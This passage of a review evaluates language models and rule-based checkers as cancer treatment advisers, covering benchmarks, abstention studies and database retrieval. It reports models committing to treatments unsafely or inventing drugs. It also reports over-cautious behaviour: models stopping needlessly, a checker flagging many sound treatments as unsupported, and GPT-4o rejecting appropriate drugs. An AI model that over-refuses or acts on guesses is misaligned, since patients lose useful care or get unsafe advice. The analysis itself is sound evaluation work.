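Where several treatments are equally good, the ceiling on agreement drops further. If a board picks one of three equivalent drugs at random, a flawless model that also names one will match it only a third of the time. Accepting partial matches is the easiest fix, but it can hide real differences between systems. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review, includes two versions of a lung cancer program that predates language models, one that followed guideline rules and one that used probabilities. The rule-based version matched the recorded treatment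 exactly in 57% of cases and the probabilistic version in 27%, but when researchers also counted partial matches, the figures were 79% and 76%.

Reviewing each disagreement between the AI and the board is more useful than reporting a percentage of agreement. In Qingdao, this review separated disagreements caused by a drug being unavailable locally from real mistakes, and in Mainz it showed which errors could injure a patient. The specialists doing the review need to be unaware of which recommendation came from the board, because otherwise they may favour their colleagues. The Indian study above hid the identity of the AI systems from reviewers, but still used the board's decision as the reference answer.

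A stronger test would randomly assign patients to a board that sees a model's recommendation or to one that doesn't, and track their outcomes. Buhr and colleagues calculated that a study like theirs would need about 240 patients to show that one model improves a board's decisions more often than another, and about 150 to show that one gives hazardous advice more often. Measuring an effect on survival would take far more patients, since detecting a harm the size of the one in PRIME takes about 630 deaths.

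## Recommending treatment when information is missing

Studies that compare AI with tumour boards mostly look at which treatment a system picks, but sometimes the right recommendation is to order a test first. If a patient has newly diagnosed metastatic colorectal cancer and nobody has tested the tumour for RAS mutations, panitumumab might lengthen the patient's life or shorten it. Amgen's label excludes patients whose RAS status is unknown, and the copy at DrugCentral calls for checking both KRAS and NRAS before the first dose.

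In the PRIME trial, panitumumab shortened median survival by 3.6 months in the 52% of patients with a RAS mutation and lengthened it by 5.6 months in the rest. As a rough estimate, giving everyone the drug would therefore add about 0.8 months on average, while testing first and treating only patients without a mutation would add about 2.7. A program that always recommended panitumumab would look mildly helpful on average, although more than half of its patients would get a drug that can't help them. Waiting for the test result usually does little harm, since FOLFOX chemotherapy can start in the meantime.

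Recommending panitumumab before a RAS mutation has been ruled out is acting too soon. If the laboratory has already ruled one out and the program still recommends more tests, it needlessly delays a useful drug. A program can also choose the wrong branch of the guideline. Cancer guidelines work like flowcharts, and a patient with a few liver metastases that a surgeon could remove belongs on a different branch from a patient whose cancer has spread widely. If the program confuses the two, it might recommend the best drug for widespread disease and omit surgery.

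### A benchmark of 2,005 decisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*) tested models for all three mistakes with a set of 2,005 questions called the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark. They based 1,586 questions on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, and a language model helped turn the guidelines' flowcharts into questions. The other 419 come from published case reports of metastatic or recurrent colorectal cancer. In May 2026 they ran the benchmark on nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. The models answered each question in one turn and could not look anything up.

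The RAS case is one of the researchers' examples of a question that calls for more information. Other questions require the model to switch to the right section of the guideline for a breast cancer patient with new brain metastases, or to decide whether a patient with liver cancer should be considered for surgery, a transplant or drugs.

A conventional program scores the answers without using a language model. It first checks whether the model was right to stop or to go ahead. If the reference answer is to stop, the program uses a dictionary of synonyms to compare the facts the model requested with a reference list. If the reference answer is to go ahead, the program compares the wording of the model's next step with the guideline's and requires an overlap of at least 0.35. It then rates the answer "correct", "partial" or "incorrect". For the case reports, the program compares the model's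 list of drugs with those the patient received. To be rated "correct", an answer needs an F1 score of at least 0.67, the right aim of treatment and no drug that the reference answer rules out.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, with 37.2% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worst, with 15.8%. For 845 of the 2,005 questions (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a correct answer.

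| Type of question | Questions | No model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among treatments the guideline permits | 920 | 200 (22%) |
| Ask for missing patient information | 348 | 165 (47%) |
| Ask for evidence that would decide between pathways | 69 | 24 (35%) |
| Move the patient to another section of the guideline | 136 | 105 (77%) |
| Choose the right pathway at the start | 110 | 71 (65%) |
| Recommend drugs for a published colorectal case | 419 | 278 (66%) |

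(The table leaves out three questions of a rare type, two of which no model solved.)

### How much the 42% means

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models share a weakness, mainly in choosing between guideline pathways. The two types of question that involve this choice have the highest failure rates of the guideline questions in the table, but they account for only 176 of the 845 unsolved questions, while the case reports account for 278.

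The case reports are the weakest part of the benchmark. Their reference answer is whatever the patient's doctors prescribed, which was often unusual because journals tend to publish unusual cases. The researchers acknowledge this. A model that recommends standard treatment for such a patient may get no credit, but this shows only that its answer did not match what the doctors did. Without the case reports, the unsolved share drops to 35.7%.

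Drug-name matching is also strict. Suppose a patient received FOLFOX plus bevacizumab and the model recommends CAPOX plus bevacizumab. FOLFOX and CAPOX are closely related chemotherapy combinations that doctors often treat as alternatives. Only one of the model's two entries matches the reference, so the answer gets an F1 score of 0.5 and a "partial". The guideline questions have a similar problem with wording. If the guideline says "evaluate for resection or transplant" and the model writes "refer to a liver surgeon", the two phrases have almost no words in common.

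Partial credit matters more than it might seem. For 481 of the 845 unsolved questions, all nine models received a "partial". Two oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and accepted 93% of them. Most of that agreement is reassuring, but one of the two would have raised 9% of the "partial" verdicts to "correct". If the program made this mistake at random, the chance that at least one of nine "partial" answers deserved full credit would be

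1 − 0.91⁹ ≈ 57%

and about 274 of the 481 questions would no longer count as unsolved. The same oncologist would have lowered 15% of the "correct" verdicts. That affects the count mainly for the 235 questions that only one model solved, and would add about 35 to the unsolved total. The unsolved share would then be about 30%. By the other oncologist's standard it would be about 37%. The program's mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, so the real correction is likely to be smaller.

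Zhang, Li and colleagues cite an average content score of only 0.09 out of 1 to argue that the partial answers to unsolved questions were not near misses, but that score comes from the same word matching. The oncologists also saw the program's verdict and the reference answer before judging, which makes agreement more likely. According to the author list, two of the researchers themselves did clinical adjudication.

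In a second, more convincing check, two other oncologists who saw no model answers reviewed the reference answers to 80 of the unsolved questions. Both called the reference answer wrong for only two questions. But the sample included just three case reports, so it supports the reference answers to the guideline questions and provides little evidence about the others.

Nobody measured how doctors would score, but a benchmark of hospital care suggests that strict matching can make good answers look poor. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 240 decision points, most of them not specific to cancer drugs, from the records of 40 patients. Three physicians worked through 50 of them under the same marking rules and beat the models' average by 19 percentage points on choosing the next actions. The models averaged about 12% on the full set, so if their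 average on the 50 was similar, the physicians scored only about 31%.

The 42% therefore shows that models often fail to match a guideline from memory, but it probably overstates how often their advice would be wrong. The differences between question types are more believable, although a recommendation to move a patient to another section of a guideline may also be hard to phrase in the guideline's own words.

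### Acting too soon and stopping too often

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went ahead with a treatment or pathway in 27% and 33% of answers, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. The benchmark defines an unsafe commitment as acting when the reference answer is to stop, or choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible. The unsafe commitment rates were 20.6% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, roughly three to five times the 4.2% to 7.7% for the other models.

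The cautious models were not obviously better at knowing when to commit. Gemini 2.5 Pro committed on at most 9% of the guideline questions and made unsafe commitments on 6.6%, so roughly three quarters or more of its commitments were unsafe. The share was about 76% for GPT-5.5 and about 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The cautious models seem to have been safer mostly because they rarely committed. About 16% of the guideline questions call for moving the patient along a pathway, so a model that commits in only 5% of its answers must often be stopping needlessly. This may also explain part of the poor results on pathway questions. GPT-5.5 did best on both types, though it got only 14% and 19% right.

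The unsafe label is open to doubt for more than half of the guideline questions, the 920 that have several permitted treatments. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that the model must select the treatment that suits the patient, but they later count the same 920 among the 84% of guideline questions on which a model should ask for more information before acting. If the model is expected to ask, one that picks FOLFOX for a patient who could have either FOLFOX or CAPOX may be recorded as unsafe. The published rates do not separate this from giving panitumumab without a RAS test, which is a very different mistake.

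The difference between Gemini versions is harder to attribute to the test itself, because the questions and marking were the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a treatment before confirming eligibility 173 times, compared with 48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stopped to ask for the deciding evidence 4 times, compared with 155. A hospital that switched to the newer version would have had a program that behaved quite differently with the same patients.

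Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best on the guideline questions, but in 6% of the case reports it recommended a drug that the reference answer ruled out, and it did so most often of the nine models.

### Mentioning the right step without choosing it

In 3.1% to 9.1% of questions, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final answer did not adopt it. Sometimes the model listed the right treatment among several permitted ones and then asked for more information. In other cases it noted that RAS and BRAF status would determine whether an anti-EGFR drug was suitable, then listed several treatments side by side.

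Zhang, Li and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than knowledge, and some surely are. However, the marking program detects the pattern by finding the correct step anywhere in the text, so a model that lists every option will fit the pattern even if it doesn't know which one is right. Declining to choose may also be sensible when the guideline accepts two treatments.

Ding and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The median F1 score was 48% for picking out the relevant evidence and 12% for choosing the next actions. Actions are harder to match than items in a record, which explains part of the drop. But the physicians' lead over the models was larger for actions (19 points) than for linking evidence to conclusions (10 points), which harder matching alone would not explain. For a patient with colorectal cancer, the risk is that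 a model correctly explains why RAS matters and then recommends panitumumab anyway.

### Do models ask for the test?

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases and tested 32 models on them. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the definitive treatment plan. The models had to request the data for each case, and on each turn a model could either request one item, such as a biopsy result, or commit to a diagnosis and plan.

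The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but 26% in the last, often after only one or two requests. They therefore missed molecular and chromosome results that determine treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. Models that gathered more information also scored higher (correlation 0.69).

The correlation across models doesn't show that asking for more information would have corrected the answers, since a stronger model may both ask more and reason better. The software may also have discouraged asking, because it ended a case after too many invalid requests. Still, the models stopped asking when the molecular results became available, which is when asking matters most in precision oncology.

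Giving a model the option to answer that information is missing does not ensure that it will do so when it should. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "insufficient information". Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the testers cut the patient's history to 20% of its content, the share of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

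Asking for a test and passing the case to a doctor are also different actions, but most tests of abstention combine them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) measured them separately. Three models saw 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients with a wide range of illnesses, without being told how much was missing. They could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or pass the case to a doctor. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was already available, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

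Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to decide or to abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With the extra options, Qwen either correctly diagnosed or handed over 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong. But it no longer gave the correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases it had got right, and it correctly diagnosed only 15 of the 63 it had abstained on. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. Qwen decided more often when it chose its own question than when the question was chosen at random (68% against 57%), though the difference could be due to chance. Its decisions were no more accurate (65% correct against 67%).

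### Omissions and errors through one cancer's care

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examined what models leave out at each step of real patients' care. The researchers used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat treated mainly with radiotherapy. They picked 941 decision points and gave each model only what the doctors could have known at the time. Specialists wrote templates of what a good answer should contain, and the researchers filled these in for each patient, producing 17,688 criteria, or about 19 per decision point. A language model then marked whether each answer met a criterion, omitted it or got it wrong. The table shows the results for criteria about the decision itself, pooled over 30 models.

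| Step of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before diagnosis | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of criteria, not patients, so one misreading can count as two errors. For example, a model that misjudges how far the lymph nodes are affected may also get the overall stage wrong. The omitted item can be a hepatitis B test, which matters before chemotherapy, or a dental check. The researchers chose patients to cover a range of situations, including uncommon ones, and warn that the rates do not estimate clinical error or harm to patients.

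Pooling also hides large differences between models, because the 30 included small ones with a few billion parameters. GPT-5.1 omitted only 0.8% of the decision criteria at the treatment step but got 29.4% of the staging decisions wrong, so staging was hard even for the best models. In this cancer, the stage largely determines the treatment, so a wrong stage puts the patient on the wrong branch of the guideline before anyone chooses a drug.

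The language model's marking was reasonably reliable. Three physicians agreed with it on 80% of criteria and with each other on 84%. Agreement was lowest on criteria about the patient's current status and whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision, where even the physicians agreed with each other on 69%. This makes any score for how well a model recognises missing information less certain.

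The researchers also varied how they phrased the request. When they asked only for an assessment and the next step, decision quality fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. A detailed checklist raised decision quality in 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but it also led 28 models to make more claims that the record did not support. One model given a checklist advised interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that the patient was still receiving it. A checklist can remind a model to mention a test, but it can also push the model to fill in items it has no information about.

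### A rule-based check on proposed treatments

Another safeguard is to have separate software check the treatment a program proposes. Ashrafi and colleagues, from the Stanford group behind the resistance study, built such a checker for lung cancer and tested it on the 500 fictional cases of OpenMTB-Audit. The proposed treatment is sound in 200 cases, and each of the other 300 contains one of five flaws: a drug for a different mutation, a drug with evidence only in another cancer, missing critical information, a harmless or uncertain variant presented as actionable, or a suitable drug recommended without an important caveat.

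Each case has one of four labels. "Supported" means the evidence backs the drug and the case includes the information needed to judge. "Partially supported" means the drug suits the mutation, but an oncologist should first consider a patient factor such as extensive earlier treatment or very poor general fitness. "Unsupported" means the evidence does not back the drug for this mutation and cancer, and "insufficient information" means the case lacks a fact needed to judge.

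The checker, MTB-AuditAgent, has seven modules that follow fixed rules and use no language model. The first extracts the facts from the case summary, the second looks up approvals and CIViC entries, and the third checks whether the drug matches the mutation and the cancer. The fourth looks for missing information about the cancer's stage, the patient's fitness, earlier treatment and confirmation of the mutation. The remaining modules assign the label, decide whether to refer the case to an oncologist and write a report. When the researchers removed parts one at a time, accuracy fell most without the module that matches drug to mutation, from 91.2% to 55.2%.

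The researchers compared the checker with mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each tested with four kinds of prompt. The table shows GPT-4o with a checklist prompt, the most accurate of the eight combinations.

| Measure | GPT-4o with checklist | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| All cases labelled correctly | 74.0% | 91.2% |
| Unsupported treatments approved | 1.7% | 0% |
| "Partially supported" cases mislabelled | 100% | 6.7% |
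| Sound treatments labelled "supported" | 75% | 84% |
| Missing information recognised | 58% | 87% |
| F1 score for referring the right cases to a doctor | 0.88 | 0.69 |

Of the 60 cases, GPT-4o rejected 29 and approved 31 without the caveat. Ashrafi and colleagues describe this loss of the "partially supported" label as over-refusal, but that fits only the rejections. The 31 approvals show too little caution. A patient who is in bed most of the day might get a drug without anyone considering whether they can tolerate it. A hospital would fix the two mistakes in opposite ways.

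The comparison favours the checker because the same people wrote the rules and the cases. Poor fitness is one reason a case counts as "partially supported" in the benchmark, and the checker has a rule that looks for it. The benchmark and the checker also take their evidence from the same knowledge base, and the researchers revised the checker after seeing 50 cases that oncologists had labelled. The researchers acknowledge all of this and don't present the result as clinical validation. The 91.2% mainly shows that the rules work as intended on cases built to fit them, and the comparison with GPT-4o provides little evidence about current language models.

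In one experiment, the researchers removed five of the 15 molecular profiles from the checker's knowledge base and ran it on the 165 cases that depended on them. It approved no unsafe treatment, but its accuracy fell to 47.9% because it relabelled sound treatments as "insufficient information". Withholding approval when information is missing is much safer than guessing, but the checker would also reject good new drugs until someone updated the knowledge base.

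The researchers' overall Safety Score barely reflected this, at 91.7 out of 100 compared with 92.4 for the full test. The score gives most of its weight to avoiding false approvals and catching flawed cases, and none to recognising sound treatments. A program that rejected every treatment and referred every patient to a doctor would score at least 80. If the 300 flawed cases are the ones that need referral, it would score 95, more than the checker.

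When most proposed treatments are sound, an over-cautious checker can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a tumour board considers 1,000 treatments, 50 of them unsupported. At the rates in the table, the checker would flag all 50, but it would also flag 16% of the 950 sound ones, or 152. About three out of four warnings would then be false, and the system's usefulness would depend on whether the doctors, who make the final check, still read them.

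It is also unclear what counts as missing information. Seven of the 16 disagreements between the two oncologists were over cases that lacked details such as the patient's fitness or earlier treatment. One oncologist followed the benchmark's definitions strictly and matched its labels in all 50 cases. The other often considered the mutation enough to judge the drug, and chose "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases with that label. Many oncologists may work this way, since some targeted tablets are mild enough for quite frail patients. Three more disagreements were over whether crizotinib, which is approved for tumours with a ROS1 fusion but may no longer be the best choice, counts as supported. Two others were over whether patients in poor condition could tolerate the drug in question well enough to go ahead.

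There is a clear reason for an AI system to stop before recommending panitumumab when RAS status is unknown, because a trial showed that the test result reverses the decision. For many other kinds of missing information, no such evidence exists, and a system that requires every field to be filled in will stop more often than some good doctors would.

### Plans that depend on the missing result

When information is missing, a program can write a conditional plan instead of guessing or stopping. The plan names the missing fact and gives a recommendation for each possible result. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer, in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. In one example, for a 68-year-old patient with a suspected recurrence of lung cancer and badly damaged lungs, the system proposed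 cautious local radiotherapy if tests confirmed the recurrence and the lungs could tolerate it, and palliative care if not.

In the main experiment, 250 physicians from 98 institutions wrote 2,250 treatment plans for 40 real cases that had no single obvious answer. Twenty senior specialists had listed beforehand what a good plan for each case should cover. Plans scored 53.4 out of 100 when physicians worked without help, 61.1 when they could search reference material and 66.3 when they used the system. The largest gains were in naming alternative treatments and the conditions for switching to them.

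The score measures how completely a plan states the specialists' requirements, so it doesn't show that patients would do better. Several authors work for Medlinker, which helped develop the system. The physicians worked on written cases with no patient waiting, and a longer plan might be less useful in a busy clinic.

For the colorectal cancer patient, a conditional plan could be to start FOLFOX and order the RAS test today, then consider adding panitumumab only if the tumour has no RAS mutation. An oncologist could act on that plan immediately and would quickly see any error in how the program interprets RAS mutations.

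## Connecting language models to curated cancer databases

A program can look up a RAS mutation in a curated database instead of relying on what a language model learned in training. In the Stanford resistance tests, models endorsed far fewer unsuitable drugs when the researchers picked out the right database entry for them. Hospital software has to find that entry itself among thousands and then apply it to the patient.

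### One question, step by step

*CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that lets a language model search CIViC through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. In the paper's example, a user asks what the variant EZH2 Y646F means in follicular lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells.

1. The language model picks out the variant and the disease from the question, and the drug if the user names one.
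2. It chooses between two tools. One fetches single studies and the other fetches summaries of several studies.
3. The server matches the names to CIViC's own labels, using lists of alternative names.
4. The server sends CIViC a query that the researchers wrote in advance. CIViC returns the matching entries, with the evidence level, a short description, a link and the number of the paper in PubMed, the main index of medical literature.
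5. The model writes an answer from these entries and links to them.

In the example, the answer describes Y646F as a mutation that activates EZH2 and makes the tumour sensitive to tazemetostat, a drug that has since left the market.

The researchers wrote the queries themselves because Claude Sonnet 4, when it wrote its own in early tests, often got CIViC's terms wrong. The name matching is cruder. The server counts how many pairs of neighbouring characters two names share:

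similarity = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in the first name + pairs in the second name)

"KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" each have eight pairs of adjacent characters, counting the space, and share seven, so their similarity is 14/16, or 0.875. An exact match scores 1, so the server picks it if CIViC lists the variant. If CIViC doesn't, the best match may be another variant of the same gene, which may need a different drug. Sotorasib, for example, blocks the G12C protein but not G12D. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not mention a minimum score below which the server reports no match, so the user would have to notice the wrong name in the answer.

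They tested GPT-5 on 100 random combinations of variant, cancer and drug from CIViC. It had to say what CIViC's evidence supports for each.

| GPT-5's access to CIViC | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 43 seconds |
| Browsing the website like a person | 83% | 425 seconds |
| The CIViC server | 95% | 43 seconds |

The test scored answers against CIViC, so no doctor judged them. GPT-5's 30% score reflects how well it recalled one database from memory and doesn't mean it is wrong about cancer 70% of the time. The test also couldn't reveal the weakness in name matching, because all its variants came from CIViC.

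### Searching by meaning

Guidelines and papers are mostly prose, so a program can't look up a variant in them by its label. Instead it cuts the text into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

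Here a and b are the two lists, and the result is 1 if they point in the same direction. This method can score a sentence and its opposite as similar because they use almost the same words. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, give the example of a question about which drug is approved for lung cancer. A passage stating that drug A is *not* approved for lung cancer may be a close match.

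Their system, the Dresden agent mentioned at the start, therefore sorts the passages twice. It splits the doctor's question into up to 12 smaller ones, finds the 40 closest passages for each, and uses a second program to re-sort them by relevance to the question. It then gives the ten best to the language model.

The format of the source also makes a large difference. *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, the first version of the study by Jun and colleagues on the Molecular Oncology Almanac, tested 234 links between a drug and a biomarker, a measurable feature of the tumour such as a mutation. The model alone was right 54–69% of the time. With the database as unstructured text it reached 73–85%, and with structured entries 91–99%. Structure also raised precision, the share of suggested drugs that were correct, from 49% to 80%.

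The published version reports up to 95% accuracy on invented questions and 93% on real ones from oncologists. The unaided model also did much better than in the first version. Dougherty, in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant*, reports that GPT-4o alone scored 86–89%, depending on the prompt, so retrieval added about six to nine points on the invented questions. The two versions may have scored answers differently, but comparing any retrieval system with a poorly prompted unaided model exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

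Physicians at Dana-Farber and other Boston hospitals supplied about 100 of the real questions. With a sample that size, 93% is consistent with a true accuracy of 86% to 97%. Some errors occurred because the model sometimes invented a drug when no approved one existed. After the researchers reduced the randomness in its output, it reported that there was no approved option. Reducing randomness makes a model stick to its most likely answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. In the Taiwanese test of evidence grading, removing randomness from Llama 3.1 barely improved its accuracy.

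### Broader sources and tumour boards

MEREDITH is a system from Munich built on Google's Gemini Pro. *Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support in Precision Oncology* (Lammert, Dreyer et al., 2024) describes testing it on ten fictional patients. The first version searched only papers listed in PubMed. After feedback from the Munich hospital's molecular tumour board, the researchers added drug approvals, trial databases, guidelines and studies of drug response in the patient's own type of cancer.

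The board also wrote the reference recommendations and judged the system's suggestions. MEREDITH offered a median of four treatments per patient, compared with the board's two, and its suggestions had 94.7% concordance with the board's recommendations. As with ChatGPT in Augsburg, longer lists make agreement easier, and some of the extra options had only laboratory evidence behind them. The researchers also improved the system using feedback on the same ten cases, so it might perform worse on new patients.

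The new sources raised the similarity between the system's wording and the board's from 0.71 to 0.76. Like the search method, this measure can rate opposite recommendations as similar, such as "give cetuximab" and "avoid cetuximab".

Guidelines also seem to be a better source than research papers alone. Two oncologists scored how an unaided model, a model that retrieved NCCN guidelines and a system that relied on the literature answered 216 case summaries. The guideline system scored best and had the lowest penalties for invented content, but it had an advantage because answers earned higher scores for agreeing with guidelines. Serious failures were rare in leukaemia but frequent in gynaecological cancers and in cancers that had spread to the brain. In breast and gastrointestinal cancers, many of the problems came from misapplied or missing biomarkers.

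### An agent that chooses its tools

The systems above follow a fixed sequence or offer the model only a couple of tools, whereas the Dresden agent has more to choose from. It runs on a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which receives the patient's summary and a short description of each tool and its required inputs. GPT-4 writes a plan, calls one or more tools, reads the results and decides whether to call others. The tools include OncoKB, PubMed, Google, a calculator, a program that outlines tumours on scans, and programs that predict KRAS and BRAF mutations from microscope slides.

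For one fictional patient, GPT-4 used the outlining program to measure a tumour on scans from different dates and calculated that it had grown by a factor of 3.89. GPT-4 also looked up the patient's BRAF V600E mutation and ROS1 fusion in OncoKB and searched PubMed and Google. The system then searched its library of about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations. For another patient, GPT-4 used the slide program to confirm a suspected BRAF mutation, then searched OncoKB for drugs that matched it.

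Ferber and colleagues tested the agent on 20 fictional patients, most with cancers of the digestive system. Four clinicians with expertise in oncology judged the answers, and when their verdicts tied, the worst one counted.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessary tool calls made | 56 of 64 |
| Expected treatments and tests mentioned | 95 of 109 |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 |
| Wrong but harmless statements | 16 of 245 |
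| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 |

GPT-4 without tools mentioned only 30% of the expected items, compared with the agent's 87%. Much of that gap arose because the researchers built the cases around scans and slides, which GPT-4 couldn't examine without the tools. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the database searches helped.

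The six harmful statements make up only 2.4% of the total, but each patient's answer contained about 12 statements. If the six harmful ones were in different answers, 30% of the patients would have received potentially harmful advice. The researchers also ran each case only once and started again whenever GPT-4 refused to answer.

A tool's mistake can affect every later step. The slide programs were trained on the same public collection that supplied the test slides, so they may make more mistakes on slides from a new hospital. But when the reported mutations contradicted the slide program's results for two patients, the agent pointed out the conflict, recommended a genetic test and gave treatment options for each possible result. The researchers had prompted it to use the tools in those two cases.

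Other models were much worse at using the tools. Llama 3 70B completed 39% of the necessary calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 8%, and Llama sometimes invented tumour locations to fill in a request. Both models have long been superseded. Models may also fail to use a tool that works. In a test on reviewing reimbursement claims, Seo (2026) found that models with access to web search used it in at most 3.2% of cases, and tended to fill gaps in the information instead of withholding judgment.

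According to the 2026 review *Precision oncology*, the Dresden study is the only direct evidence on truly autonomous agents in cancer care. Another review, *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), notes that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems on simulated or past cases.

### When the search finds the wrong text

Retrieval helps only if the source contains the answer and the search finds it. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions with 511 questions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*. Microsatellite instability is a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, and tumours that have it often respond to immunotherapy. Of the questions, 250 came from guidelines and 261 from research findings in the team's own database, MSICKB. Two experts rated every answer from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude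 Opus 4.

Claude answered 64% of open-ended research questions correctly with an elaborate prompt and no retrieval, and 90% when it could search both the guidelines and MSICKB. But the same group wrote the questions from MSICKB, so it always contained the answers.

Searching a mismatched source gave worse results. GPT-4o got 63% of the guideline questions right when it could search only MSICKB, compared with 96% when it searched the guidelines and 95% when it searched both. The counts below show what happened to Claude's errors on the research questions when it could search only guidelines. They are calculated from the published percentages, and the counts without retrieval are those that best fit the percentages.

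| Claude Opus 4, 261 multiple-choice research questions | No retrieval | Guidelines only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 225 | 190 |
| Wrong answer | 35 | 25 |
| Declined, and the answer wasn't in the text | 1 | 41 |
| Declined, although the answer was in the text | not applicable | 5 |

The researchers call the shift from fabricated answers to refusals highly favourable, since fabrication fell from 97% of errors to 35%. But Claude gave only 10 fewer wrong answers, and it also gave 35 fewer correct ones. This might still be a good trade for drug choices, because a doctor who gets a refusal will look elsewhere.

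Once the models had a source to search, failing to find the right passage became the main cause of error, often causing more than half of the mistakes. The software gave the model only three passages and didn't re-sort them, so a better search would probably have avoided some of these failures.

*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with real cases from a tumour board in Tübingen. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, access to PubMed and asked it about patients the board had already discussed. Board members rated 87% of the retrieved articles as irrelevant and 53% of the treatment suggestions as "off-base". When a clinician wrote the questions, the figures fell to 68% and 37.5%. The off-base percentages fit 10 of 19 suggestions and 3 of 8, so that drop could be due to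 chance.

The automatic search used only the cancer type and gene name, for example "occult metastatic melanoma NRAS". A search like this can return articles about any NRAS mutation, not just the patient's. Berman and colleagues reported that longer searches returned too much noise.

Looking up a variant by its identification number can make a language model's summary more accurate. In *Precision Grounding*, Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 50 genetic variants using either a web search or records that a program fetched by number from three curated databases, including ClinVar. A genetics expert who didn't know which method had produced each summary rated accuracy at 4.02 out of 5 for web search and 4.76 for the records. Web search sometimes led GPT-4o to summarise the wrong variant, and fetching records by number prevented this. With both methods, GPT-4o sometimes overstated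 how harmful a variant was.

### Outdated approvals

Besides missing recent approvals, a language model may recommend drugs that have left the market since its training. Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025), in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, tested five systems on 50 questions about multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells. Three specialists rated the answers without knowing which system produced each one.

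Four of the five systems, including the retrieval chatbot Myelo, recommended belantamab mafodotin while it was off the market. Two recommended melflufen, which was no longer available in the United States. Myelo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggested a four-drug combination that the FDA had not yet approved. Trial results can justify a treatment before regulators act, but the doctor needs to know that it isn't approved. All five often left out talquetamab, a newer drug, where it would have been appropriate.

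The specialists rated 59% of Myelo's answers as mostly or completely accurate, compared with 65% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no specialised database. An agent called HopeAI scored 82%, but two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. Specialists would have used only 25% of HopeAI's answers without editing, and at most 6% of any other system's. The paper dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives o1-preview's release date as September 2024, so it is hard to be sure which approvals each system's information could have covered.

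Retrieval from an up-to-date source solves much of the problem. In the microsatellite study, GPT-4o without retrieval answered 84% of questions correctly when the findings predated the end of its training and 76% when they were newer. On the newer questions, it scored 97% with MSICKB but only 55% with guidelines alone. There were probably few newer questions, because all of these percentages are consistent with a set of 38.

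The database also has to stay current. Experts update the Molecular Oncology Almanac every month or quarter, as needed. With quarterly updates, a newly approved treatment would take about six weeks on average to reach the assistant, and a withdrawn drug could stay in the database for up to three months. Jun's assistant also lets users choose a region, because a drug approved by the FDA may not be approved in Europe.

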